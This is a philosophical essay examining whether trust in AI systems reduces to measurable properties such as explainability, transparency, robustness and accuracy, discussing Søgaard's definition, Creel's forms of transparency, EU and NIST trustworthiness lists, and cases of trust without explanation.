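# Does trust in AI reduce to explainability, transparency and robustness?

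## Trust, reliance, and the three properties of a system

Researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy study when people trust AI systems, for a diagnosis, a credit decision or a route home, and whether they are right to do so. Companies and public bodies publish lists of properties meant to make a system worth trusting. The assessment list of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, for instance, has seven requirements, including transparency and technical robustness, and other lists add explainability. Many engineers and regulators treat the question of trust as settled once a system does well on such a list. The reductive proposal is the philosophical thesis that a full analysis of trust in an AI system needs only explainability, transparency, robustness and similar measurable properties. Many philosophers reject it, arguing mostly from imagined cases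 in which a system has the listed properties without being trusted, or is trusted without having them. Whether such a case refutes the proposal depends a good deal on what the words used to describe it mean.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is a simpler notion than trust. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's formula that to rely on X to do something is to act on the supposition that X will do it. X can be a person, an artefact or a natural process, such as the tide a sailor relies on when planning to leave at high water. A supposition is weaker than a belief, so we can rely on something we doubt. Someone who crosses a rotten bridge because the other road is under water relies on the bridge while fearing that it will give way. Pettit (2004) holds that relying on someone to behave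 in a certain way is not markedly different from relying on a bridge or a clock.

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, that person accepts some vulnerability and relies on the other party to be competent and willing. Trust is usually limited to particular tasks. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase. They disagree about whether that factor is an expectation of goodwill, an expectation that the other party will keep a commitment, or something else, though many accept that a person can be betrayed when trust is broken but only disappointed when mere reliance fails.

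*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that trust commonly has a thinner meaning in informatics, where it is a willingness to rely on a system's ability to perform specific actions within a defined context. In this sense of the word, there is no extra factor to look for, and the reductive proposal is close to true by definition. It is also of little interest, since the philosophers who reject it are talking about the richer attitude. Ferrario takes neither side and treats trust as a quantity that belongs to reliance itself, higher when the reliance needs less checking or rests on stronger confidence. On his view, all reliance involves some trust.

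Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust in a person or system well placed. It is a property of that person or system, whereas trust is an attitude of whoever does the trusting, so either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives an example of each case. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her, since they did not know she was unqualified. Conversely, prejudice about gender or race can lead a listener to withhold trust from a speaker who deserves it, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker analyses as a form of injustice. Withholding trust does not always involve distrust, since most people neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair their car.

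The same gap exists with machines. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, and point out that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people to trust it.

### Explainability, transparency and robustness

Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's outputs in terms a given person understands. It depends on the person, because an account that satisfies a statistician may be useless to a patient.

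Transparency is the degree to which people can know a system's algorithm, its code and its individual runs. Opacity, the lack of transparency, may come from secrecy, as when a company will not show its code, or from a system being too complex for people to understand. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets secrecy aside and examines the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three forms of transparency.

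Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. Genetic programming often produces systems that lack it. The method assembles program fragments into programs, tests them on a task, and then recombines and mutates those that perform best. The final program works, but its algorithm may be so long and unintuitive that its makers know only what class of algorithm it belongs to.

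Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors, including integration errors that cosmologists had not known about.

Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, and such an error leaves no trace in the algorithm or the code. Similarly, some American courts use risk scores that draw on arrest records, and if the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, reading the program will not reveal the bias in the data.

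Creel argues that any of these can exist without the other two. For example, an engineer who has every weight in a small neural network has enough structural knowledge to trace an image through all its layers and predict the classification. The same engineer may have very little functional knowledge, and may not know why the network succeeds or how much each artificial neuron contributed.

Robustness is the stability of a system's performance when conditions change. It differs from reliability, which engineers define, according to *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, as the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time. Roughly, reliability is how accurate a system is under the conditions in its specification, and robustness is how little its accuracy falls as conditions move away from them. A program that diagnosed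 patients by tossing a fair coin would be perfectly robust but worthless, because it would be right about half the time in every hospital and every season. A defender of the reductive proposal therefore needs to add accuracy to the list, which the phrase "similar measurable properties" allows.

A small medical classifier is enough to show how the three properties differ. Suppose it reads a patient's record and outputs "flu" or "no flu", and its makers build three versions of it.

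The first version is a neural network trained on one hospital's winter admissions. Its makers attach LIME, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME queries the network from outside, observes how the output shifts as the input varies, and fits a simple linear model to the pattern around the individual patient. The weights of that simple model serve as the explanation. In the example that Durán and Pozzi use, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor now has an account in her own vocabulary, although nobody has learned what algorithm the network carries out, and in July, or in a clinic that keeps its notes differently, the accuracy may collapse. This version has explainability and neither of the other two. (Critics would grant it less. As *Justifiability and AI* records, they describe such approximations as mere rationalisations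 after the fact.)

For the second version, the makers replace the network with a weighted sum of six hundred laboratory values. They publish the formula, the code and a log of every run, so a determined programmer could recompute any result. This version has all of Creel's forms of transparency. But a patient who asks why the answer was "flu" gets six hundred small numbers, and no handful of them accounts for the result. The weights also stop giving accurate results as soon as the laboratory buys new equipment.

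The third version is a much larger network, trained on records from many countries, with no explanation tool attached. It is right about nine patients in ten in both winter and summer, and in both teaching hospitals and village surgeries, but nobody can say how. It is robust, opaque and unexplained. Real models can be somewhat like this. Creel mentions Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy predicts victory for the party in power. The correlation has proved fairly robust, but the process behind it remained obscure.

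### What a reduction claims

In the sense used here, one thing reduces to others if each of them is necessary for it, together they are sufficient, and nothing is left over. For example, being a triangle reduces to being a closed plane figure with three straight sides. A figure that lacks any of these features might not be a triangle, and having all of them is all there is to being one.

Applied to trust, the formula needs some care, because trust is an attitude and robustness, for example, is a feature of a machine. A person can trust a system that has none of the listed properties, just as Alemi's patients trusted a fraud. The sensible version of the reductive proposal therefore has two parts. A system is trustworthy for a task if and only if it is explainable, transparent, robust and so on, each to a sufficient degree:

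*W* ⇔ (*E* ∧ *T* ∧ *R* ∧ *M*)

where *W* stands for trustworthiness and *M* for whatever other measurable properties belong on the list. To trust the system is then to rely on it because one takes it to have these properties, and the trust is well placed when it does have them. Goodwill, commitment and the rest either turn out to be measurable properties under another name or play no part.

Even a list of properties that identified trustworthy systems infallibly might not explain what trustworthiness consists in. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observe that such a list would still leave open why it includes those properties and not others. Similarly, a high temperature is evidence of flu, but flu consists in infection with an influenza virus. A laboratory test that never erred would provide better evidence than a thermometer, but a positive result would still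 only be evidence of the disease.

A property can be evidence of trustworthiness or part of what trustworthiness is. If explainability is only evidence, a system may be fully trustworthy without it, and other evidence, such as a long record of correct diagnoses, can take its place. But if explainability is part of what trustworthiness is, no record of success will make up for its absence. Much of the writing on trustworthy AI recommends a property without specifying which role it plays. Regulators can often leave this open, since good evidence is worth demanding either way. A defender of the reductive proposal has to settle it, because the proposal is a claim about what trust and trustworthiness are.

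### Four questions that are easy to run together

What causes people to trust a system is an empirical question. Creel notes that doctors have cited the lack of an explanation as their reason for not using diagnostic aids, even ones shown to reduce errors. The assumption that explanations raise trust is called the explainability-trust hypothesis, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) gives two reasons for caution about it. A good explanation may reveal an error, which should lower trust, and people sometimes trust a system because of the mere illusion of an explanation. Everett and colleagues call the evidence on whether interpretability increases trust mixed. Such evidence alone could not establish or refute the reductive proposal, because something can cause trust without being part of trustworthiness, as a reassuring voice might.

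The meaning of the word "trust" is a separate question, and ordinary usage is some evidence about it. In one study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of African respondents, asked an open question about what trust means. Many answers used words such as reliability, and transparency came up regularly, but explainability and robustness seldom did. Respondents also tended to mix the technical vocabulary with honesty, integrity and respect. This makes the reductive proposal harder to defend as a report of what people mean. It is less of a problem if the proposal is meant to replace a muddled everyday idea, but its proponents then need to argue that the replacement loses nothing important.

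Whether trust is justified depends on the trusting person's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its target is in fact trustworthy. Alemi's patients may have been justified in their trust, given what they knew, but it was not well-grounded.

The last of the four, what makes a system trustworthy, concerns the system itself, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Writers can shift between this and whether trust is well-grounded without marking the change. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a dispute between two philosophers, Baron and Fan. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan replies that opacity makes such systems inappropriate to trust. Robertson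 thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. But Baron's condition concerns the user's evidence and Fan's objection concerns the nature of the system, so it is not obvious how far they contradict each other.

### How an imagined case tests a reduction

Two kinds of counterexample can refute a claim that certain properties are necessary and sufficient for trust. In a necessity case, trust is present and apt although one of the properties is absent. In a sufficiency case, all the properties are present but trust is absent or misplaced.

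Philosophers tested theories of trust in this way long before anyone applied the method to AI. Some hold that trusting a person to do something requires believing that the person will do it. But a parent might lend a teenager the car without that belief, hoping that the trust itself will make the teenager more responsible. If that is trust, belief is not necessary for it. Another theory holds that trust is reliance on another's goodwill. But a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so such reliance is not sufficient for trust.

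The qualifications in the two definitions exclude stories that would prove nothing. In a necessity case, the person's trust in an opaque system has to be apt, because people trust many things foolishly. In a sufficiency case, the story has to make it reasonable to refuse to trust a system with every listed property, or show that trusting it would be a mistake, since a refusal alone may be mere prejudice.

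A sufficiency case also undermines the reduction more than a necessity case does. A convincing necessity case only removes a property from the list. If people can aptly trust the third flu classifier, explainability and transparency are not necessary for trust, but trust might still reduce to robustness and accuracy. A critic needs a sufficiency case to show that trust involves something beyond measurable properties.

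A defender can reply to either kind in several ways. They can deny the verdict and say that the parent merely gambles on the teenager. They can deny the description and argue that a property which seems absent is present, or the reverse. They can also amend the theory. Zac Cogley handled the case of the confidence trickster by requiring the truster to believe that the other party *owes* them goodwill, which the trickster does not believe about the victim. Such amendments are respectable as long as they are specific. The reductive proposal faces a stricter limit, because anything a defender adds to the list must also be a measurable property.

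## The argument that trustworthiness consists of measurable properties

The reductive proposal arose because researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops tools such as LIME, wanted people to trust their models but had no agreed way of telling whether anyone did. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Došilović, Brčić and Hlupić (2018) called trust "hard to formalize and quantify" and reported that researchers usually pursued explainability and interpretability as intermediate goals instead. They also held that trust in areas such as healthcare and finance requires a rationale for the model's decision.

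Intermediate goals are harmless if people remember what they are for, but this literature often treated them as ends in themselves. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a guide for engineers, describes explainability as a fundamental factor that determines trust in AI technology. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) searched a collection of papers on responsible AI for discussions of trust and sorted the 172 most substantial ones by ethical principle. Of these, 108 dealt with transparency and explainability, compared with 23 on accountability and 23 on reliability and safety. Many of the papers assumed, often without evidence, that explanations build trust.

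In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) quotes the survey's remark about intermediate goals and objects that a good explanation may be a good reason for distrust. A mechanic might truthfully explain that he hit the bonnet with a wrench and the engine started. The explanation is complete and easy to follow, but it gives the customer good reason to use another mechanic. The example shows that explainability is not enough by itself. Someone who also asks for accuracy and robustness can accept this, since hitting the bonnet rarely starts an engine.

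Software engineering uses cruder proxies for trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* reports that several studies with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon measured trust in coding assistants by adoption, or by how often programmers accept the generated code. But a programmer with a deadline may accept code she distrusts, so an acceptance rate measures behaviour, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

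### The lists and their standing

Engineers were listing the properties of trustworthy systems well before the current interest in AI. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) traces the practice to American research programmes that began in 2001 and to a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that Bill Gates sent in January 2002. For AI systems, Wing's list includes accuracy on unseen data, robustness to changes in the input, and explanations users can understand. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) quotes an older definition by the computer scientist Brian Randell that mentions only reliance. It counts a computer system as trustworthy when "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". Policymakers who adopted the engineers' vocabulary therefore also adopted something close to the reductive proposal, whether or not they meant to.

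In its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Commission's expert group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. Politi (2022), in *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, lists them and notes that the list is not exhaustive. The seven are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency (which includes explainability), diversity and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines have never been law, although Durán and Pozzi find their principles echoed throughout the specialised literature. The EU's AI Act of 2024 recalls the seven requirements in its preamble as non-binding principles and imposes separate legal duties.

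The guidelines do define trust in their glossary. The definition, borrowed from the research literature, covers beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. According to the glossary, people do not usually ascribe trust to machines. But the group did not derive its seven requirements from this definition, and none of them explicitly tests for benevolence.

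The main US list is in the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes trustworthy systems as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these is a listed characteristic, though fairness is close to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), the American Bankers Association and eight other trade associations asked the government in February 2026 to preserve the framework's core structure.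 In April, NIST announced plans for an additional profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

NIST comes closest to defining trustworthiness in the framework when it remarks that a trustworthy system often has to meet many criteria that matter to its stakeholders. A company can learn from this remark that it should ask its customers and regulators what they care about, but not what the criteria have in common or why meeting them would make a system worthy of trust rather than just useful or legal.

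Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, observe that regulators, standards bodies and academics now share a vocabulary of such properties and expect a trustworthy system to have all of them at once. The formal version of the reductive proposal expresses this requirement as a conjunction. However, the properties can conflict. Li and colleagues point out that protecting data privacy may interfere with explaining an output in detail, and Wing suggests that people might give up some accuracy for a fairer model. The proposal therefore needs thresholds for the properties, and setting them requires some idea of what the properties are for.

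Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, complain that position papers frequently analyse technical and regulatory strategies in detail but leave the concept of trustworthy AI unanalysed. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European group, told a newspaper shortly before the guidelines were published that "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense and that the companies involved were using the idea for ethics washing. A checklist cannot answer the charge of nonsense, because using one assumes that a machine is the kind of thing that can be trustworthy.

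### From checklists to definitions

A few researchers have tried to define trustworthiness. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) adopts a definition by Jacovi and colleagues, on which a machine is trustworthy to a contract if and only if it can maintain that contract. A contract is any legal or social agreement about what the machine should do. If people expect a shopping recommender to be accurate and fair but don't expect it to explain itself, explainability is not part of that contract. The definition accounts for the variation between lists, since different tasks come with different contracts.

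Others have tried to derive the longer lists from a few basic properties. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports Devitt's view that trustworthiness rests on reliability and accuracy, and that all the other properties follow from these two. Dorsch and Deroy's *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) argues that we do not need morally trustworthy AI. On their view, reliability scores are a good indicator of a system's competence and let people decide how far to rely on it.

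People who build such systems describe trustworthiness in much the same way. Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in industries from telecommunications to banking, and found that they largely agreed on what "trustworthy" means in practice. A trustworthy system does what it ought to do, does it consistently, and does nothing else, a definition that makes no reference to goodwill. A software architect in defence surveillance explained that users will abandon a system that gives a completely different result when they repeat a request, and that the system must not communicate with a secret server. The agreement is some evidence that the reductive proposal captures a notion of trustworthiness used in practice, though engineers discussing their own work are the people most likely to hold that notion. One practitioner said that he did not trust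 AI at all, and put his confidence in human validation and quality gates instead.

### Søgaard's four definitions

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, gives the idea a philosophical defence in *Can machines be trustworthy?* (2023). Instead of starting from a list for machines, he starts from what philosophers have written about trustworthy people, and asks how much of it still applies when the trusted party is a machine. He compares four definitions, in which A is the trusted party and B is the one who trusts:

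- D1: A is trustworthy for B if A performs reliably for B.
- D2: A is trustworthy for B if A has discretion and goodwill toward B.
- D3: A is trustworthy for B if A has the relevant competence and responds directly to B's dependence on A.
- D4: A is trustworthy for B if A is reliably competent.

D2 comes from the philosopher Annette Baier. D3 comes from Karen Jones, who holds that a trustworthy person must be moved by the fact that someone is depending on them. D4 is Søgaard's own proposal, which replaces the responsiveness in D3 with reliability.

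He uses "reliability" to mean consistency, whether the behaviour is good or bad. He recalls a lawyer who accused another of exploiting vulnerable people by relying on their poor memories. Those people were in a sense reliable, since they could be counted on to forget. D1 is therefore too weak, as it would count someone who is dependably bad at the task as trustworthy.

Competence is the ability to do something almost every time under standard conditions, meaning conditions like those already observed. Søgaard imagines a culture in which people only juggle indoors, in very bright rooms. A juggler who succeeds in those rooms is competent, but if she drops everything when the light changes slightly, she is not reliably competent. In machine learning, competence becomes accuracy and reliability becomes robustness, so the final definition is that a machine is trustworthy for B if it "exhibits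 high accuracy and robust performance across B's use cases".

Søgaard writes his definitions with "if", which makes the conditions sufficient, while the formula he gives for their common structure makes them necessary. He later treats accuracy and robustness as both, so the definition is best read as a biconditional:

*W*(A, B) ⇔ *Acc*(A, B) ∧ *Rob*(A, B)

where *Acc* and *Rob* stand for high accuracy and robust performance on the tasks for which B uses A. Explainability and transparency have disappeared from the formula. This is the reductive proposal in a stronger form, since it has fewer conditions for a counterexample to attack. It also goes some way towards meeting Simion and Kelp's complaint that a list does not explain its own contents. Accuracy and robustness are there because they are what competence and reliability amount to in a machine, and competence and reliability are things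 we already look for in people.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, argue that a purely epistemic account of trust can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI. Søgaard can reply that a reliable machine may be consistently bad, which a trustworthy machine cannot be. But when engineers call a machine reliable, they usually mean that it does its job well and keeps doing it, and in that sense his definition does not distinguish trustworthy machines from reliable ones.

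### The charge of circularity

The move from D3 to D4 needs an argument, because Jones regards responsiveness as the very thing that makes trustworthiness more than reliability. Søgaard reconstructs her reasoning in four steps:

1. Trustworthiness requires competence.
2. Because humans can hold back their competence, trustworthiness also requires direct responsiveness in humans.
3. Machines cannot be directly responsive.
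4. Therefore machines cannot be trustworthy.

Søgaard argues that the condition in step 2 addresses a human weakness. A capable friend may decide not to help, so we want some assurance that our counting on her will motivate her to help. He assumes that machines have no will and so can't choose to withhold help, which would make the condition unnecessary for them. He therefore says that Jones's argument begs the question, because her definition already contains its conclusion.

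Søgaard's main illustration is a driver, C, who may be a human or a machine. A driving test shows that C drives well under ordinary conditions, and is therefore competent. To be trustworthy, C must also keep driving well when conditions change. Responsiveness to the passenger would secure this in a human driver, but a machine can be just as steady without it. D4 lets us assess C before we know whether it is a human or a machine, and compare taxi drivers with driverless taxis on the same scale. Søgaard also notes that Baier and Jones both speak of trusting institutions. A post office follows rules rather than responding to individual customers, and we stop trusting it when it breaks those rules.

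The fault that Søgaard finds depends on the scope of step 2, so "circular" is not quite the right word for it. If step 2 covers only humans, the conclusion does not follow, because the step does not cover what a machine needs. If step 2 covers everything, the conclusion follows, but anyone who thinks that machines can be trustworthy will reject the step. Jones therefore needs a reason for requiring responsiveness that does not reduce to the human ability to hold back.

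*(E)-Trust and Its Function* may supply such a reason. It draws on work by Jones and Thomas Simpson about what trust is for, and argues that trust and trustworthiness help people overcome vulnerabilities. If people developed the notion of trustworthiness because they needed others to take their dependence into account, responsiveness is part of the notion's purpose rather than a condition added to handle one kind of trusted party. A similar reply can be made to the postal example. The people who write the delivery rules may do so because the public counts on the post, in which case the rule-makers are the ones being responsive. Søgaard has shown that Jones's definition alone cannot settle whether machines can be trustworthy. It remains open whether trustworthiness consists only of reliable competence.

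### What counts as competence

In Søgaard's definition, "accuracy" means whatever measure suits the task. Plain accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, can mislead. If one patient in a hundred has flu, a program that always outputs "no flu" is 99% accurate but finds no cases. Its F1 score for detecting flu, which combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of real cases found, would be zero.

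This flexibility lets Søgaard treat Baier's conditions as part of competence, with discretion becoming privacy. A psychologist who repeats what patients tell her is a bad psychologist, but a talkative mechanic may still be a good mechanic. A program that transcribes court hearings and leaks the participants' data is a bad transcription program, even if it gets few words wrong. But a program that identifies the genre of old paintings, trained on public collections, has no private data to protect. Leaking its training data might even make it better at its task, because a user who asks why it called a painting surrealist may want to see the training pictures that led to the answer.

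Søgaard treats goodwill as aligned purpose, a match between what a technology is for and what its users want from it. Teaching software has to follow sound teaching principles and a chatbot must not be toxic, so Søgaard would include these requirements in the measure of each one's performance. A program that labels parts of speech has no comparable requirement.

Privacy, at least, can be measured. Søgaard mentions differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a model can reveal about anyone in its training data. In the standard version, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε means better protection. A buyer of court software could therefore demand a maximum ε as well as a maximum error rate. Aligned purpose has no comparable measure. Tests for toxic language exist, but a chatbot can score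 low on toxicity without serving its user's purposes.

Including so much in competence also risks making the definition untestable, because a defender could answer every counterexample by declaring the missing feature a part of competence. To prevent this, the defender has to state the performance measure for a task before hearing the counterexample. It also matters whose measure it is. Nyrup's *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Simion and Kelp, raises the problem of systems that reliably fulfil functions hostile to the person relying on them. Søgaard's definition partly avoids this problem because it refers to B's use cases, not the manufacturer's.

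### Accuracy and robustness in three centuries

Accuracy and robustness can pull apart, as Søgaard shows with programs that identify the authors of texts from the eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Suppose that three such programs, X, Y and Z, have the following F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Program | 18th century | 19th century | 20th century | Mean | Gap between best and worst |
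|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62 | 60 | 61 | 61 | 2 |
| Y | 96 | 90 | 66 | 84 | 30 |
| Z | 84 | 82 | 80 | 82 | 4 |

One can measure robustness by the gap between the best and worst scores, or by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. X's scores differ from its mean by 1, −1 and 0 points, so its variance is 2/3. Y's differ from its mean by 12, 6 and −18 points, so its variance is 168. By either measure X is far more robust than Y, but Y is far more accurate on average.

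Suppose a library wants to use one of the programs on texts from all three centuries and requires a mean of at least 80 and a gap of at most 10. X fails on accuracy, Y fails on robustness, and only Z is trustworthy for the library. If nobody can build Z, the library has no trustworthy program. Søgaard accepts this consequence and says that trustworthy AI will occasionally be impossible.

X counts as more robust than Y because its scores vary less, even though Y's worst score, 66, is higher than X's best. A defender of the reductive proposal would do better to set a minimum score for each program's worst century. If the minimum is 75, Z passes with 80, while X fails with 60 and Y with 66. This single condition covers both accuracy and robustness, and it never passes a program while failing another that scores higher in every century.

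The answer still depends on the user. For an editor who works only on eighteenth-century letters, Y's trouble with later texts doesn't matter, and Y is the best of the three, with a score of 96. Søgaard's definition accounts for this well because it makes trustworthiness a relation between a system and the person who uses it. On this view, a certificate of trustworthiness that names no use would be incomplete. The definition sets no minimum score. The right minimum presumably depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the program's properties cannot determine it.

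### Transparency as a substitute for missing tests

If trustworthiness is accuracy and robustness, it is not obvious why so many people ask for transparency. Søgaard answers that looking inside a system can reveal something about its robustness that we have not been able to test.

He takes his example from Dean Pomerleau's 1993 doctoral thesis on ALVINN, one of the first self-driving cars. It had a camera on its roof and a neural network that turned the camera's images into steering. Pomerleau trained it on a dirt road with a small but distinct ditch on the right, and it learned to drive in that direction without difficulty. When Pomerleau turned it round, so that the ditch was on the left, it stayed on the road but swerved from edge to edge. He examined the network's hidden units, the artificial neurons between the input and the output, and found that some had learned to detect the ditch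 as well as the road.

A car that needs a ditch on its right is not reliably competent. We could discover this by driving it in the other direction or by inspecting the network. Søgaard thinks most feature attribution methods, a family that includes LIME, would also detect the reliance on the ditch. He concludes that transparency has no unique epistemic value, because more data could have revealed anything it reveals. It is useful when the data are private or do not exist yet. Transparency can be enough to establish that a system is trustworthy, but a system can be trustworthy without it.

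In other words, transparency is evidence of trustworthiness and no part of it. Necessity cases about opaque systems therefore do his definition no harm.

ALVINN supports the argument a little less clearly than it seems to. Inspecting the network might have warned Pomerleau that the car would swerve, but he found the problem in a road test and looked inside the network afterwards to explain it. The test did not reveal the cause. The angle of the sun or the slope of the road could also have confused the car, and telling these possibilities apart by testing alone would have taken more drives, on roads with the ditch on the left and on roads without one. More data can replace inspection if someone knows which data to collect and has time to collect them. But a passenger deciding whether to get into the car today has no data from tomorrow's roads, so it is not much help to her that testing and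 inspection would be equivalent once all the data were in.

Søgaard warns that some methods for analysing networks may mislead. This fits his view, since an unreliable method of inspection is poor evidence. The warning is harder to reconcile with the view that explainability is part of trustworthiness, because anyone who holds that view must say whether a convincing but false explanation counts.

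### The sleepwalker and the guarantor

Søgaard drops responsiveness as a requirement, which seems to make too many things count as trustworthy. Jones holds that one can only trust things that have wills. Suppose your best friend often sleepwalks. You might rely on her to do it tonight, but it would be strange to trust her to, since she does not will it. Yet a reliable sleepwalker appears to count as trustworthy if trustworthiness requires only reliable competence.

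Søgaard accepts that unconscious people can be trustworthy. He distinguishes relying on someone's sleepwalking, which means expecting the usual pattern, such as once a fortnight, from trusting someone as a sleepwalker, which means expecting them to do it well by whatever standard applies. If the standard is speed, a light sleeper who can walk fast in all sorts of conditions might be a trustworthy sleepwalker without ever having sleepwalked. He also contrasts "I trust you will vote" with "I trust you vote". The first concerns the other person's intentions, but a sleepwalker who reached the polling station and filled in the form would make the second true. This contrast is not enough to support his claim, because "I trust" often means only "I presume", as in "I trust you slept well".

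More importantly, Søgaard argues that competence needs a standard. An apple cannot be good or bad at being an apple until someone wants to eat it or paint it. Cars already have a standard, because people make them for a purpose and we know what good driving is. Søgaard calls this derived intentionality, meaning that the machine has no intentions but its designers had some when they made it.

In Søgaard's account, designers also act as guarantors. Users can rarely test a product thoroughly, so they trust that someone has carried out the proper checks. A guarantor can say that the product works, under which conditions, and by what measure. If the maker of a robot built to sleepwalk told you to trust it to do so tonight, you would have a reason to expect success that you do not have with a human friend. According to Søgaard, this backing also explains why people feel betrayed, not just disappointed,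 when a product fails.

Setting a standard adds nothing beyond measurable properties, since a designer can write the purpose and the required scores into a specification. Vouching for the product may add something. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes our trust in engineers as an indirect relationship in which they "stand behind" the artefacts that we rely on directly. Someone who stands behind a product makes a commitment that they can break, and the expectation that a commitment will be kept is one of the main candidates for the extra factor. Søgaard removed that factor from trust in the machine, but trust in the manufacturer may still involve it.

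He can reply that the car's trustworthiness depends on how it drives and the company's on how honest it is, and that the company's word is only evidence about the car, as a test record would be. This protects his definition of trustworthiness. It helps less with an account of trust, which his definition does not supply. Ferrario, by contrast, treats trust as a quantity of reliance. Suppose a woman buys a driverless car because its maker assures her that engineers have tested it in every season. They have not, but by luck the car is accurate and robust on every road she will ever use. When she learns the truth, she has good reason to feel betrayed, even though she is no less safe. A defender can answer that the company wronged her and the car did not. But then part of her trust when she got into the car was trust in the company.

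## Cases of trust without explanation

Søgaard left explainability and transparency out of his definition because he treated them only as evidence of accuracy and robustness. Other writers also exclude them, citing cases in which people appropriately trust someone or something without any explanation of how it works.

How much a case of trust without explanation proves depends on who can explain the system. Most drivers cannot explain how their brakes work, but a mechanic can, so well-placed trust in brakes refutes only the requirement that every user understand what she uses. A defender of explainability can still require that somebody understands the system, or at least that somebody could. Only a case of well-placed trust in which no explanation is available to anyone would refute that weaker requirement.

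### Soldiers, children and dogs

A sergeant shouts at a soldier to get down, and she drops to the ground without asking why. A child swallows a bitter medicine because his mother gives it to him. Neither has been given a reason, and both seem to act on trust. If the sergeant is experienced and the mother careful, it would be odd to call the soldier or the child foolish. These cases are meant to show that people can aptly trust without an explanation.

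However, discipline might make the soldier drop even for a sergeant she despised, in which case she obeys without trusting. The child's trust is well-grounded, but he has little to justify it because he could not tell a careful mother from a careless one. The sergeant and the mother could also give their reasons afterwards, so an explanation exists even though the person who trusts them does not have it.

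Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues more generally that trust does not require transparency, because people trust each other without being able to see into each other's minds. He adopts a scheme by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" for four things: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Suppose the makers of an opaque military system test it under a great many conditions, and it always does its job and holds back whenever the target is unclear or many civilians might die. Wood thinks we could reasonably judge this system capable, reliable and, though the word is somewhat awkward here, ethical.

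Wood compares such systems to trained animals. Other writers have compared them to child soldiers, but he thinks children at war are too unpredictable for that comparison. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood takes this as evidence that trust depends more on familiarity than on knowledge of the mechanism. He admits that familiarity alone may not make owners good at predicting their animals. This weakens the example as a test of whether trust requires explanation, since trust that exceeds the owner's ability to predict the animal may not be apt.

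People are also less like opaque machines than the argument requires. We cannot inspect a colleague's brain, but we can ask her why she did something, so she is largely explainable without being transparent. Some human skills are neither explainable nor transparent. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gives the example of written numbers, which people and neural networks both recognise without being able to explain how. A bank trusts a clerk to read handwritten cheques without asking her how she recognises each digit.

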